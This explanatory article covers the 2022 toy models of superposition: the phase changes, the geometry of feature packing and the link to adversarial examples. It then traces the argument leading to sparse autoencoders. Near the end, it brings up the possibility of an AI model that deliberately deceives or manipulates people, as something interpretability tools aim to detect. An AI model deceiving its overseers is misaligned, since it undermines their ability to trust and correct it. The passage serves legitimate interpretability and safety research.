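# Toy models of superposition and the research on sparse autoencoders that grew from them

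## Neurons, directions and the puzzle of neurons with several meanings

Superposition occurs when a layer of an artificial neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input, such as a picture containing a dog or a text being in French. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers study the numbers inside a trained network to try to work out how it produces its outputs. The standard reference on superposition is *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic. They demonstrated superposition in very small networks that they had trained for the purpose. Several years of research followed on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for separating the features that a large model has mixed together.

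### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and then applies a nonlinear function. Its output for a given input is the layer's activation vector. If this vector has 500 entries, we can treat it as a point in 500-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

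A common nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). It changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. ReLU acts on each entry separately, and in a layer with a nonlinearity of this kind, each entry is a neuron. A neuron "fires" on an input, or responds to it, when its value is well above zero.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it through one matrix and adds its output back through another. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on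 each token separately. They multiply the stream vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinearity to each entry and project the result back down into the stream.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, there are therefore 100 neurons in the earlier layers for every dimension of the stream, and another 100 in the later layers. Any information the earlier neurons pass to the later ones has to fit through the stream.

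### What it means for a feature to lie along a direction

Suppose a layer has only two entries, and the network represents "this text is in French" along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the value for a text is 5, the network adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the activation vector. Taking the dot product with the same direction recovers the value. This means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

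When several features are present, their contributions add up. If feature i has the value xᵢ and the direction Wᵢ, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work this way. Its best-known illustration comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The hypothesis only requires the step from feature values to activation vector to be linear, so the features themselves can be very complicated functions of the input, such as whether the pixels of a photograph show a dog.

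Researchers still disagree about what should count as a feature. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and leaned towards one without committing to it.

### Privileged bases

If features are directions, it matters whether the coordinate axes are likely to be among them. There is no reason to expect this in the residual stream. If we built a rotation into every matrix that writes to the stream and undid it in every matrix that reads from it, the coordinates would hold different numbers but the model would give the same outputs. Nothing in the architecture makes the stream's 17th coordinate more meaningful than any other direction, so the stream has no privileged basis.

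ReLU breaks the symmetry because its effect depends on where the axes lie. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if the same vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. This dependence on the axes may encourage features to line up with them during training. A layer whose axes matter in this way has a privileged basis. In a transformer, the MLP activations have one, and strictly speaking only they have neurons. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron responds to, though the answer may still be several unrelated things.

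The rotation argument holds for what the finished network computes, but training can still favor particular axes of the residual stream. Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers certain stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, saw the same thing in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should spread out over many coordinates. Yet when they trained a version with a normalization step that rotation doesn't affect and then rotated the finished model at random, its error hardly changed. They ruled out the normalization step as the cause of the outliers, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and were left suspecting Adam, a widely used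 training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each weight separately.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons are easy to understand. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, mainly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dog heads seen from any side. They understood the mechanism behind the curve neurons well enough to write the weights by hand and get much the same behavior.

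Olah and colleagues also describe a neuron, labeled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To test whether these share a property that people overlook, such as a texture, they used feature visualization, which means optimizing an image so that it excites the neuron strongly. This produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtler shared property. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic.

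Such neurons are a serious obstacle to reading a network's algorithm off its weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which researchers cannot consider individually.

*Zoom In* also proposes an explanation. A middle layer of InceptionV1 has a pure car neuron, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the mixing is useful, since the network already had a pure car neuron. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can still tell them apart, and the network saves neurons for other tasks. They called this superposition, though later work reinterpreted the evidence. Superposition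 relies on the fact that an n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues reported little success in understanding MLP neurons, except for some about 5% of the way through the model that often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. MLP layers hold around two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so most of the model remained unexplained.

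### Earlier work on sparse mixtures

Neuroscientists had met a related problem decades before. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, a 1996 letter to *Nature*, started from the conjecture that any natural image is a combination of a few elements out of a large set. This is sparsity: each element is absent, or zero, most of the time. They treated an image as a weighted sum of patterns and let an algorithm learn the patterns by minimizing a cost with two parts,

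cost = (error in rebuilding the image) + λ × (penalty for spreading activity over many patterns),

where λ sets the balance between the two. From small patches of ten photographs of the American northwest, 16 pixels on a side, the algorithm learned 192 patterns. Most were short, oriented bars and edges at various scales, much like the stimuli that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. The more telling result for the present subject came from artificial data. There Olshausen and Field knew which patterns had gone into the images, and the algorithm recovered them, even when they overlapped. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, went on to the case in which the patterns outnumber the effective dimensions of the input. Neuroscientists call the method sparse coding and computer scientists call it dictionary learning. In neuroscience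 the neurons are usually the sparse code; interpretability researchers turn this around and look for a sparse code hidden in the neurons.

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, deals with an easier version of the problem, in which one already knows how the mixing works. Normally one needs as many measurements as there are unknowns. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, showed that far fewer can suffice if the unknown signal is sparse. In their opening example, they rebuilt a standard test image from medical scanning exactly, using frequency samples along 22 radial lines. The image consists of flat regions, so it changes at only a few places, and they picked the image with the least total variation among all those consistent with the samples. For signals that are mostly zeros, the corresponding rule is to pick the candidate whose entries have the smallest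 sum of absolute values. In their numerical tests, this rule recovered the signal more than 90% of the time when the number of nonzero entries was at most an eighth of the number of measurements. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, extended the result to random linear measurements in general.

The number of measurements sufficient to recover a signal grows roughly as k log(n/k), where n is the signal's length and k is the number of nonzero entries. If the measurements correspond to a layer's dimensions and the entries to features, a layer could hold many more features than dimensions, provided that few features are active at once. The analogy is limited because compressed sensing allows any amount of computation for the recovery, whereas the next layer of a network has only a single matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity.

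The same idea had appeared in research on language. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, but standard methods give it only one vector. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors each sense would have on its own, where each weight is that sense's share of the word's occurrences. They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into artificial words with two meanings. For one standard method, the cosine similarity between the artificial words' vectors and the predicted sums was 0.91 with a thousand pairs and 0.77 with 30,000 (1 would mean the same direction).

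Knowing that a vector is a sum does not identify its parts, since one can split a vector in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues addressed this by using sparse coding to decompose the whole vocabulary at once, so that "tie" in the clothing sense had to share a component with "shoe" and "jacket". They found about 2,000 components, which they called atoms of discourse, and each word needed just a few of them. Word vectors of this kind usually have a few hundred dimensions, so there were more atoms than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues describe this work as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of.

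### Several meanings without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as a two-neuron example in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. Feature A starts along the first neuron's axis and feature B along the second's, so each neuron has one meaning. After both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, A lies along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (−0.71, 0.71). Either feature alone now changes the value of both neurons, so both are polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, so a readout along A's direction gives exactly the value of A whatever B does. There is no superposition because there are only two features in two dimensions, and rotating back restores the original arrangement.

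If a third feature is added to the same plane, the three directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another. If they are evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart, each unit of one feature adds −0.5 to the readout of each of the others. This false signal is called interference. Rotation cannot remove it because rotation preserves the angles between directions. The definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt requires, in addition to overlap, that a single decoding procedure can recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

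The rotated pair does not carry over directly to the output of a ReLU layer, where no neuron can go below zero, but neurons in such a layer can still respond to more than one variable. For example, a small network can multiply two numbers x and y by using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4 and approximating the two squares with its neurons. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that respond to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions. A neuron that seems to have several meanings may also be tracking a single concept that the person studying it lacks.

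Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. The cause affects how the features can be separated. The right rotation will separate them if they are simply not aligned with individual neurons. But if there are more features than neurons, researchers need to find more directions than there are neurons, which requires a method like sparse coding.

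By 2022 the hypothesis had a name and several precedents, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration of it in a neural network. They wanted to find out whether a network can represent more features than it has dimensions and, if so, when training produces such a representation and when it gives each feature its own dimension.

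## The toy model of 2022 and what it showed

Researchers don't know in advance which features a real network represents, so they can't compare the number of features with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial inputs in which each entry was defined to be a feature. They trained a small network to reproduce these inputs after passing them through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were features, then checked which features it could still reproduce.

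### The setup

An input x is a list of n numbers, called features. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In most experiments the features are independent and share the same S, so each is active with probability p = 1 − S.

The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The matrix W turns the n features into m hidden values, where m is smaller than n. Its i-th column, Wᵢ, is the direction along which the network stores feature i. Multiplying by the transpose Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of these directions, which gives a readout for every feature. The network then adds a bias to each readout and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the weighted squared error

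L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

Elhage and colleagues chose this data to match three things they believed about real features. First, each feature is rarely present. Most tokens, for example, do not refer to Martin Luther King. Second, there are more features than neurons, since a language model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. Third, some features matter more than others. For example, detecting floppy ears helps a network a lot if it has to tell dog breeds apart.

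After training, the length of Wᵢ shows whether the network represents feature i. A length of about 1 means that it does, and a length of about 0 means that it does not. A feature has a dimension to itself if its direction is perpendicular to all the others. Like the residual stream, the hidden layer has no privileged basis, because rotating every direction together leaves WᵀW unchanged.

### What the ReLU changes

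For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the final ReLU. Such a linear network does essentially the same as principal component analysis, a standard method for summarizing data with a few directions. They adapted an earlier result on linear networks to show that its loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network, the overlap always adds at least as much to the second sum as the extra features subtract from the first. A linear network therefore represents the m most important features, each in its own dimension, and drops the rest, however sparse the data are.

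The ReLU can remove some of the interference between features. Suppose only feature i is active, with the value 1. The readout for another feature j is then Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ, and the correct output is zero. If the two directions point away from each other, the dot product is negative and the ReLU replaces it with zero. Negative interference therefore causes no error as long as only one feature is active. A small positive dot product would cause an error, but a negative bias can push the readout below zero, where the ReLU removes it too. The bias also reduces the readout of features that are active, and the network compensates by lengthening their direction vectors.

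Sparsity determines how often features are active at the same time. The loss is a weighted average over inputs with no active features, one active feature, two, and so on. As p approaches zero, nearly all inputs have at most one active feature, which the ReLU handles well.

In one series of experiments, the network had 20 features, five dimensions and importances that fell by 30% from each feature to the next. The linear network always kept the five most important features, and so did the ReLU network when every feature was always active. As the data became sparser, the ReLU network represented more features, at first by placing the less important ones in opposite pairs while each of the most important ones kept a dimension to itself. A smaller example had five features in two dimensions. With dense data, the network stored the two most important features at right angles. At 80% sparsity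 it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single hidden dimension. It can be worked out by hand by comparing two ways of using that dimension.

The first gives the dimension to feature 1, with W = (1, 0). The network then reproduces feature 1 perfectly and knows nothing about feature 2, so the best it can do is to use the bias to output that feature's average. The average is p/2, because the feature is active with probability p and has a mean of 1/2 when active. The expected squared error of such a guess is the variance. The mean of x² for a uniform value between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so

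loss = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

The second stores the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active and x₁ is larger, the first output is x₁ − x₂ and the second is 0, so each is wrong by x₂. In general both outputs are wrong by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6. There are two outputs, and both features are active with probability p², so

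loss = p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

Sharing a dimension gives a lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.031 with a dedicated dimension and 0.003 with a shared one. Without the ReLU, the weights (1, −1) would give a loss of at least 2(p/3 − p²/4), twice the loss from dropping a feature, because each feature would disturb the other's output whenever it was active.

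This calculation compares only these two configurations and does not prove that either is the best possible. The result also depends on how the values are read back. Shi and colleagues analyze a version in which each feature is either on or off. They show that when two features share a dimension in this way, no linear readout can explain more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout becomes almost perfect as the features become rarer.

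### The phase change

The same arithmetic gives a boundary for features of unequal importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and an extra feature has importance r, with r at most 1, dropping the extra feature adds r(p/3 − p²/4) to the loss and sharing the dimension adds (1 + r)p²/6. Sharing therefore gives the lower loss when p < 4r/(2 + 5r). For r = 1 this threshold is again 4/7. For r = 0.1 it is 0.16, so a feature one tenth as important shares the dimension only if both features are fairly rare.

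The two loss curves cross at the boundary, where the better set of weights jumps directly from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice. They mapped it by varying the importance of the extra feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability of activity from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. The map has three regions, in which the network drops the extra feature, stores it in superposition or gives it the whole dimension. It resembles the map they calculated by comparing three candidate sets of weights, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). They found a similar pattern for three features in two dimensions.

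Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, then solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases and found a configuration missing from the three candidates. When both features are common and important, both weights are about 0.71. The network stores the sum of the two features and outputs half of it for each, so its output does not distinguish them. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realized this could happen with uncorrelated features.

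Because the network has no biases, outputting the average of two equally important features works better than dropping one of them. Averaging gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, while dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3 because the network has to output 0 for it. With biases, the network could output the dropped feature's mean instead, which would reduce the loss to p/3 − p²/4, the same as averaging.

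McGrath's solution also shows that the phase change is partly gradual. Between some regions, the best weights change smoothly from one arrangement to another, which explains a blurred patch on the map where the three regions meet. The change from opposite directions to confused features, however, appears to be a jump.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied how sparse the features were. As the features became rarer, the number of dimensions per represented feature stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity, rather than falling steadily as the researchers had expected. At 1/2, the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, with each pair sharing one dimension.

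They then defined a dimensionality for each feature,

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The bottom measures how much all the features, including i itself, extend along its direction. A feature perpendicular to all the others has D = 1. In an opposite pair, D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each of the other two directions has a dot product of −1/2 with the first, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

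When they plotted D for every feature in every network, the points gathered on a few values:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another would spread out over a sphere. The two problems are related because, if every stored feature has a direction of length 1, the biases are zero and only one feature is active at a time, minimizing the loss means placing points on a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible.

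The features in the 30-dimensional space split into small groups, each perpendicular to the rest. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and, at right angles to it, a pair pointing in opposite directions, so three of them have D = 2/3 and two have D = 1/2. Features in different groups do not interfere with each other, which limits the total interference when several are active.

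Unequal features distort the shapes. Starting from a pentagon in which each feature was active 5% of the time, Elhage and colleagues changed the frequency of one feature. When it became more common, the other four moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved toward it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rarer feature. Here too the loss curves of the two arrangements crossed. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, did not easily move a network from one arrangement to another, so networks often ended up in the worse one. In other experiments, correlated features tended to end up perpendicular where there was room.

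In a network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, the dimensionality of individual features jumped between values during training, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps of this kind. McGrath's calculation may explain the jumps, since for some settings the loss has two separate minima and a feature could jump from one to the other.

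### Dimensions as a budget

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the dimensionalities add up to roughly the number of hidden dimensions when the features are packed efficiently. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, had been working on a similar model and turned this observation into a theory. Scherlis and colleagues (2022) defined the capacity of a feature in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, and Shi and colleagues show that it is the same quantity as D. For any set of directions, the capacities add up to at most m. Thirty dimensions therefore have room for 60 features in opposite pairs or 75 in pentagons, and any feature that gets more capacity leaves less for the others.

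In the model that Scherlis and colleagues analyzed, training then divides a fixed amount of capacity among the features, and each increment goes to the feature where it lowers the loss most. Very important features get a full dimension and unimportant ones get nothing. Whether features in between share dimensions depends on kurtosis, which for a feature with mean zero is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x². Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. Sharing can help only if the kurtosis is above 3, its value for a normal distribution. For example, a feature that is active with probability p and then uniform between −1 and 1 has a kurtosis of (p/5)/(p/3)² = 9/(5p), which is above 3 when p is below 0.6.

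This explains why sparsity encourages superposition, but the threshold applies to a model with a quadratic loss and independent features. The geometry also depends on these choices. Shi and colleagues point out that the quadratic model can favor one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU model forms small polytopes. Redwood's researchers also found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions.

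The number of features that fit also has an upper limit, which is lower than the number of almost perpendicular directions because the network has to recover sums of several active features. Elhage and colleagues used a theorem from compressed sensing to show that, under suitable conditions on W, accurate recovery requires m to grow at least in proportion to n × p × log(1/p). For a fixed p, the number of features can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of dimensions. How many fit into each dimension depends on how rare they are.

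### Computing with shared neurons

The hidden layer in the experiments so far had no neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues first put a ReLU on that layer as well. They used ten features and five neurons, trained 1,000 networks at each sparsity level and kept the best one. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron responded to one feature. When they were active between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron and the next three shared the remaining two. Below about 8%, every neuron was polysemantic.

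This model has a weakness. A network that only has to copy its input has no use for a ReLU in the middle and will get around it if it can, for instance with large positive biases that keep every neuron in the range where the ReLU does nothing. They therefore switched to a task that requires the nonlinearity. The features now ranged from −1 to 1, and the network had to output the absolute value of each, using separate matrices for input and output:

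h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature. With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this solution.

Elhage and colleagues then gave it 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features under the obvious scheme. When features were active 30% of the time or more, every neuron still represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number of highly polysemantic neurons represented features of low importance. At 0.1%, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic, and the network approximated absolute values for more features than it had neurons. The losses don't measure how much it gained by doing so, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

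"Toy Models of Superposition" traces how two features share a neuron in one of these networks. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2), and the network multiplies the result by 1/2 for the output of feature a and by 2 for the output of feature b. If a = 1 and b = 0, the neuron's value is 2. The output for a is 1, which is correct, but the output for b is 4 when it should be 0. If b = −1 and a = 0, the neuron's value is 1/2. The output for b is 1, which is correct, and the output for a is only 1/4 too high. Feature a therefore interferes with b much more than b does with a. A second neuron corrects the large error by strongly inhibiting the output for b whenever a is positive. This pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

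At medium sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would think it represented a single feature. Researchers had seen this in language models, where neurons often appear to respond to one feature at their strongest activations and to several at weaker ones. Elhage and colleagues took the results as support for the idea that real networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". But the absolute value is a very simple function that acts on each feature separately, and they left open whether it is typical. Later theoretical work has calculated how much a layer can compute when features share neurons.

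### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the network makes a large error. Superposition makes the output for one feature, which would otherwise depend only on that feature, depend a little on many others. An attacker can therefore construct an adversarial example by nudging all of those other features at once so that their small effects add up.

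Elhage and colleagues tested this on the toy model with changes of at most a tenth of the average input's length. Following the gradient, the usual way to find attacks, worked badly because the ReLUs in very sparse networks output zero about 99% of the time. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. The formula for D suggests why, since without the bias and the ReLU, and for directions of length 1, the largest squared error that a change of a given size can cause in feature i is proportional to 1/Dᵢ.

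Training the network on such attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since other good explanations exist.

The later evidence that Shi and colleagues review is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied small classifiers with a narrow layer and found that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded once the layer was as wide as the number of classes. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features in trained networks and found that it sometimes rises as the networks become more robust, the opposite of what we would expect if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability to attacks. Their estimate depends on sparse autoencoders, so it may partly reflect how they work. The mechanism is well supported in small networks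 built to have a bottleneck, but nobody has shown how much it matters elsewhere.

### Replications

Before publication, Elhage and colleagues sent an early draft to researchers at other organizations, who wrote their own code from the description. Kshitij Sachan at Redwood, McGrath, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI all reproduced the basic results. Sachan and McGrath also reproduced the phase diagrams, and Sachan reproduced the plateaus in the run with 400 features. Wu and Mossing also reproduced the clustering of dimensionalities and the jumps during training, and found the replication surprisingly easy. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student at Tübingen, later replicated the experiments with ReLU neurons in the hidden layer.

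These replications make it very unlikely that the results came from a bug or a lucky run. However, they all used the same kind of artificial data, so they could not show whether real networks behave the same way.

### What the model takes for granted

The toy model makes at least six simplifying assumptions:

- The features are given in advance. Elhage and colleagues knew what the features were because they had made them. Their preferred definition of a feature, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, is hard to apply to a feature that has only ever turned up in a mixture.
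- Features are stored linearly. The equation h = Wx rules out anything else, although other schemes exist. A network could, for example, pack 0.37 and 0.52 into the single number 0.352, using the first digit for a rounded version of the first value and the remaining digits for the second. Elhage and colleagues showed that a smoothed version of this trick can beat linear compression on dense data, but they doubted that large models use it much because unpacking the values takes many neurons.
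- Each feature is a single number with a single direction. The model has no features that need several dimensions.
- Features are sparse, and in most experiments equally so.
- Features are mostly independent. Only a few of the experiments included features that tend to occur together or to exclude one another.
- The task is mostly reconstruction. The network has to give back its own input, with importances that the experimenters chose. A layer in a language model has to help predict the next token, and no term in its training objective rewards it for preserving a feature as such.

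The experiments tested whether a network whose features are already linear will represent more features than it has dimensions. Because of the first three assumptions, they could not have produced evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

### What the authors expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but they thought that superposition itself and the split between neurons with one meaning and neurons with several were likely to generalize, and that the link to adversarial examples might too. They were much less certain about the polytopes and the learning dynamics. They found some of the geometry "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly specific to the toy model.

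They were confident mainly because the toy model agrees with what researchers had seen in real networks. Real layers often contain both clean and polysemantic neurons, as the toy layers do at medium sparsity. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth, which the model would predict if later layers detect rarer things, since a floppy ear is less common than an edge. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are extremely polysemantic. The model would predict this too if that layer has to identify, for instance, whether "die" is an English, German, Dutch or Afrikaans word, because its features would then be very sparse.

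This support is fairly weak. The observations were already known when Elhage and colleagues built the model, and they all concern polysemantic neurons, which can also arise without superposition. Nobody had measured how sparse the features in those layers are. Elhage and colleagues listed among their open questions how realistic the toy models are and whether a statistical test could detect superposition in a real network. They cared about the answers largely because they hoped a complete list of a model's features would one day help show that the model is safe.

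## The argument from the toy model to sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to show that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Ordinary testing can't show this, because testers only see what the model does on the inputs they try. In the section of their paper called "The Strategic Picture of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues argue that the most promising route is to identify every feature in the model.

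### What a complete list of features would be good for

A claim that a model never does something covers everything inside the model. With a complete list of the model's features, researchers could check such a claim feature by feature. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

Elhage and colleagues hoped to support subtle claims about a model, for example that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a computation. They explain in a footnote that the more obvious claim, that the model has no deception feature at all, is not quite what they want, since a model that represents the world has to represent its unpleasant parts too. It needs some notion of deception to follow a story in which someone lies.

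If every neuron had one meaning, a list of the neurons would be a list of the features. Even in a layer without a privileged basis, researchers could find one feature's direction, remove it from the activation vectors and look for the next one in what remained. Neither method works with superposition, and removing one direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. Conversely, someone who knew all the feature directions could use compressed sensing to convert the activation vectors into those of a larger network without superposition. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat listing the features and "solving superposition" as the same problem.

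They also warn that superposition makes much simpler methods unreliable. For example, one might test whether a model is being manipulative by measuring how closely its activation vector matches those from known examples of manipulation. But if unrelated features have overlapping directions, two vectors can be similar even when their inputs have nothing relevant in common.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to solve superposition. The first is to train models without it. In the toy models, penalizing the size of the hidden activations is enough to do this, although it raises the loss. They expected the loss to rise a lot in language models, which store information about people, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far fewer than one token in a million. The second is to train a model as usual and then work out which directions its features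 lie along. The third is a hybrid that reduces superposition during training and decodes the rest afterwards. A small reduction should barely raise the loss, because training tends to settle at a point where small changes in superposition make little difference to it.

An advantage of decoding an ordinary model is that its performance doesn't change. The method is to collect many activation vectors as the rows of a matrix H, then look for matrices A and B such that H ≈ AB. The rows of B are the feature directions, and the entries of A give how strongly each feature is active in each vector. Most entries of A should be zero, because only a few features are active in any one vector.

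Elhage and colleagues expected this to be hard for four reasons. Nobody knows how many rows B should have. The resulting features would be "virtual neurons" that match no component of the architecture. For a large model, H might have millions of columns and billions of rows, and B might need a thousand times more features than there are neurons. Finally, training has already fixed how much the features overlap, so the decoding must handle however much overlap there is.

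Researchers at Anthropic tried all three approaches. They gave up on training models without superposition because, even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons still had several meanings (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*).

A small calculation shows how training can favor a neuron with two meanings. Suppose there are four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. The network has a single neuron that is either on or off. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the network gives the correct token probability 1 when that feature is present and ⅓ otherwise, for a loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two features, the network always gives the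 correct token probability ½, and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture would not produce language models in which every neuron has one meaning, and they turned to decoding.

### The six premises

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues wrote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that dictionary learning is the natural approach for anyone who accepts the linear representation and superposition hypotheses. They also credit the toy models paper with triggering the effort to apply it. But the full argument, from the toy model to a tool that makes AI safer, needs more than those two hypotheses. It has six premises:

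1. Each feature is a single direction. If some features need several dimensions, a list of directions will break them into pieces.
2. Features are sparse and independent. Sparsity is what makes it possible to recover more features than there are dimensions. If two features usually occur together, a method that looks for sparse descriptions may merge them.
3. Neurons are hard to read because features outnumber them. If neurons have several meanings for some other reason, there may be no larger set of features to find.
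4. A sparse dictionary recovers the network's own features. Otherwise its entries may reflect the text that researchers fed in, or the way they trained the dictionary.
5. Knowing the features explains the computation. Researchers have to get from what a network represents to how it works out its answer.
6. A list of features serves safety work. It has to help people detect or prevent dangerous behavior, preferably better than cheaper methods do.

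The toy model assumed that each feature is a single direction and that features are sparse and mostly independent. It left open whether researchers could recover the features from a real model, and what they could do with them.

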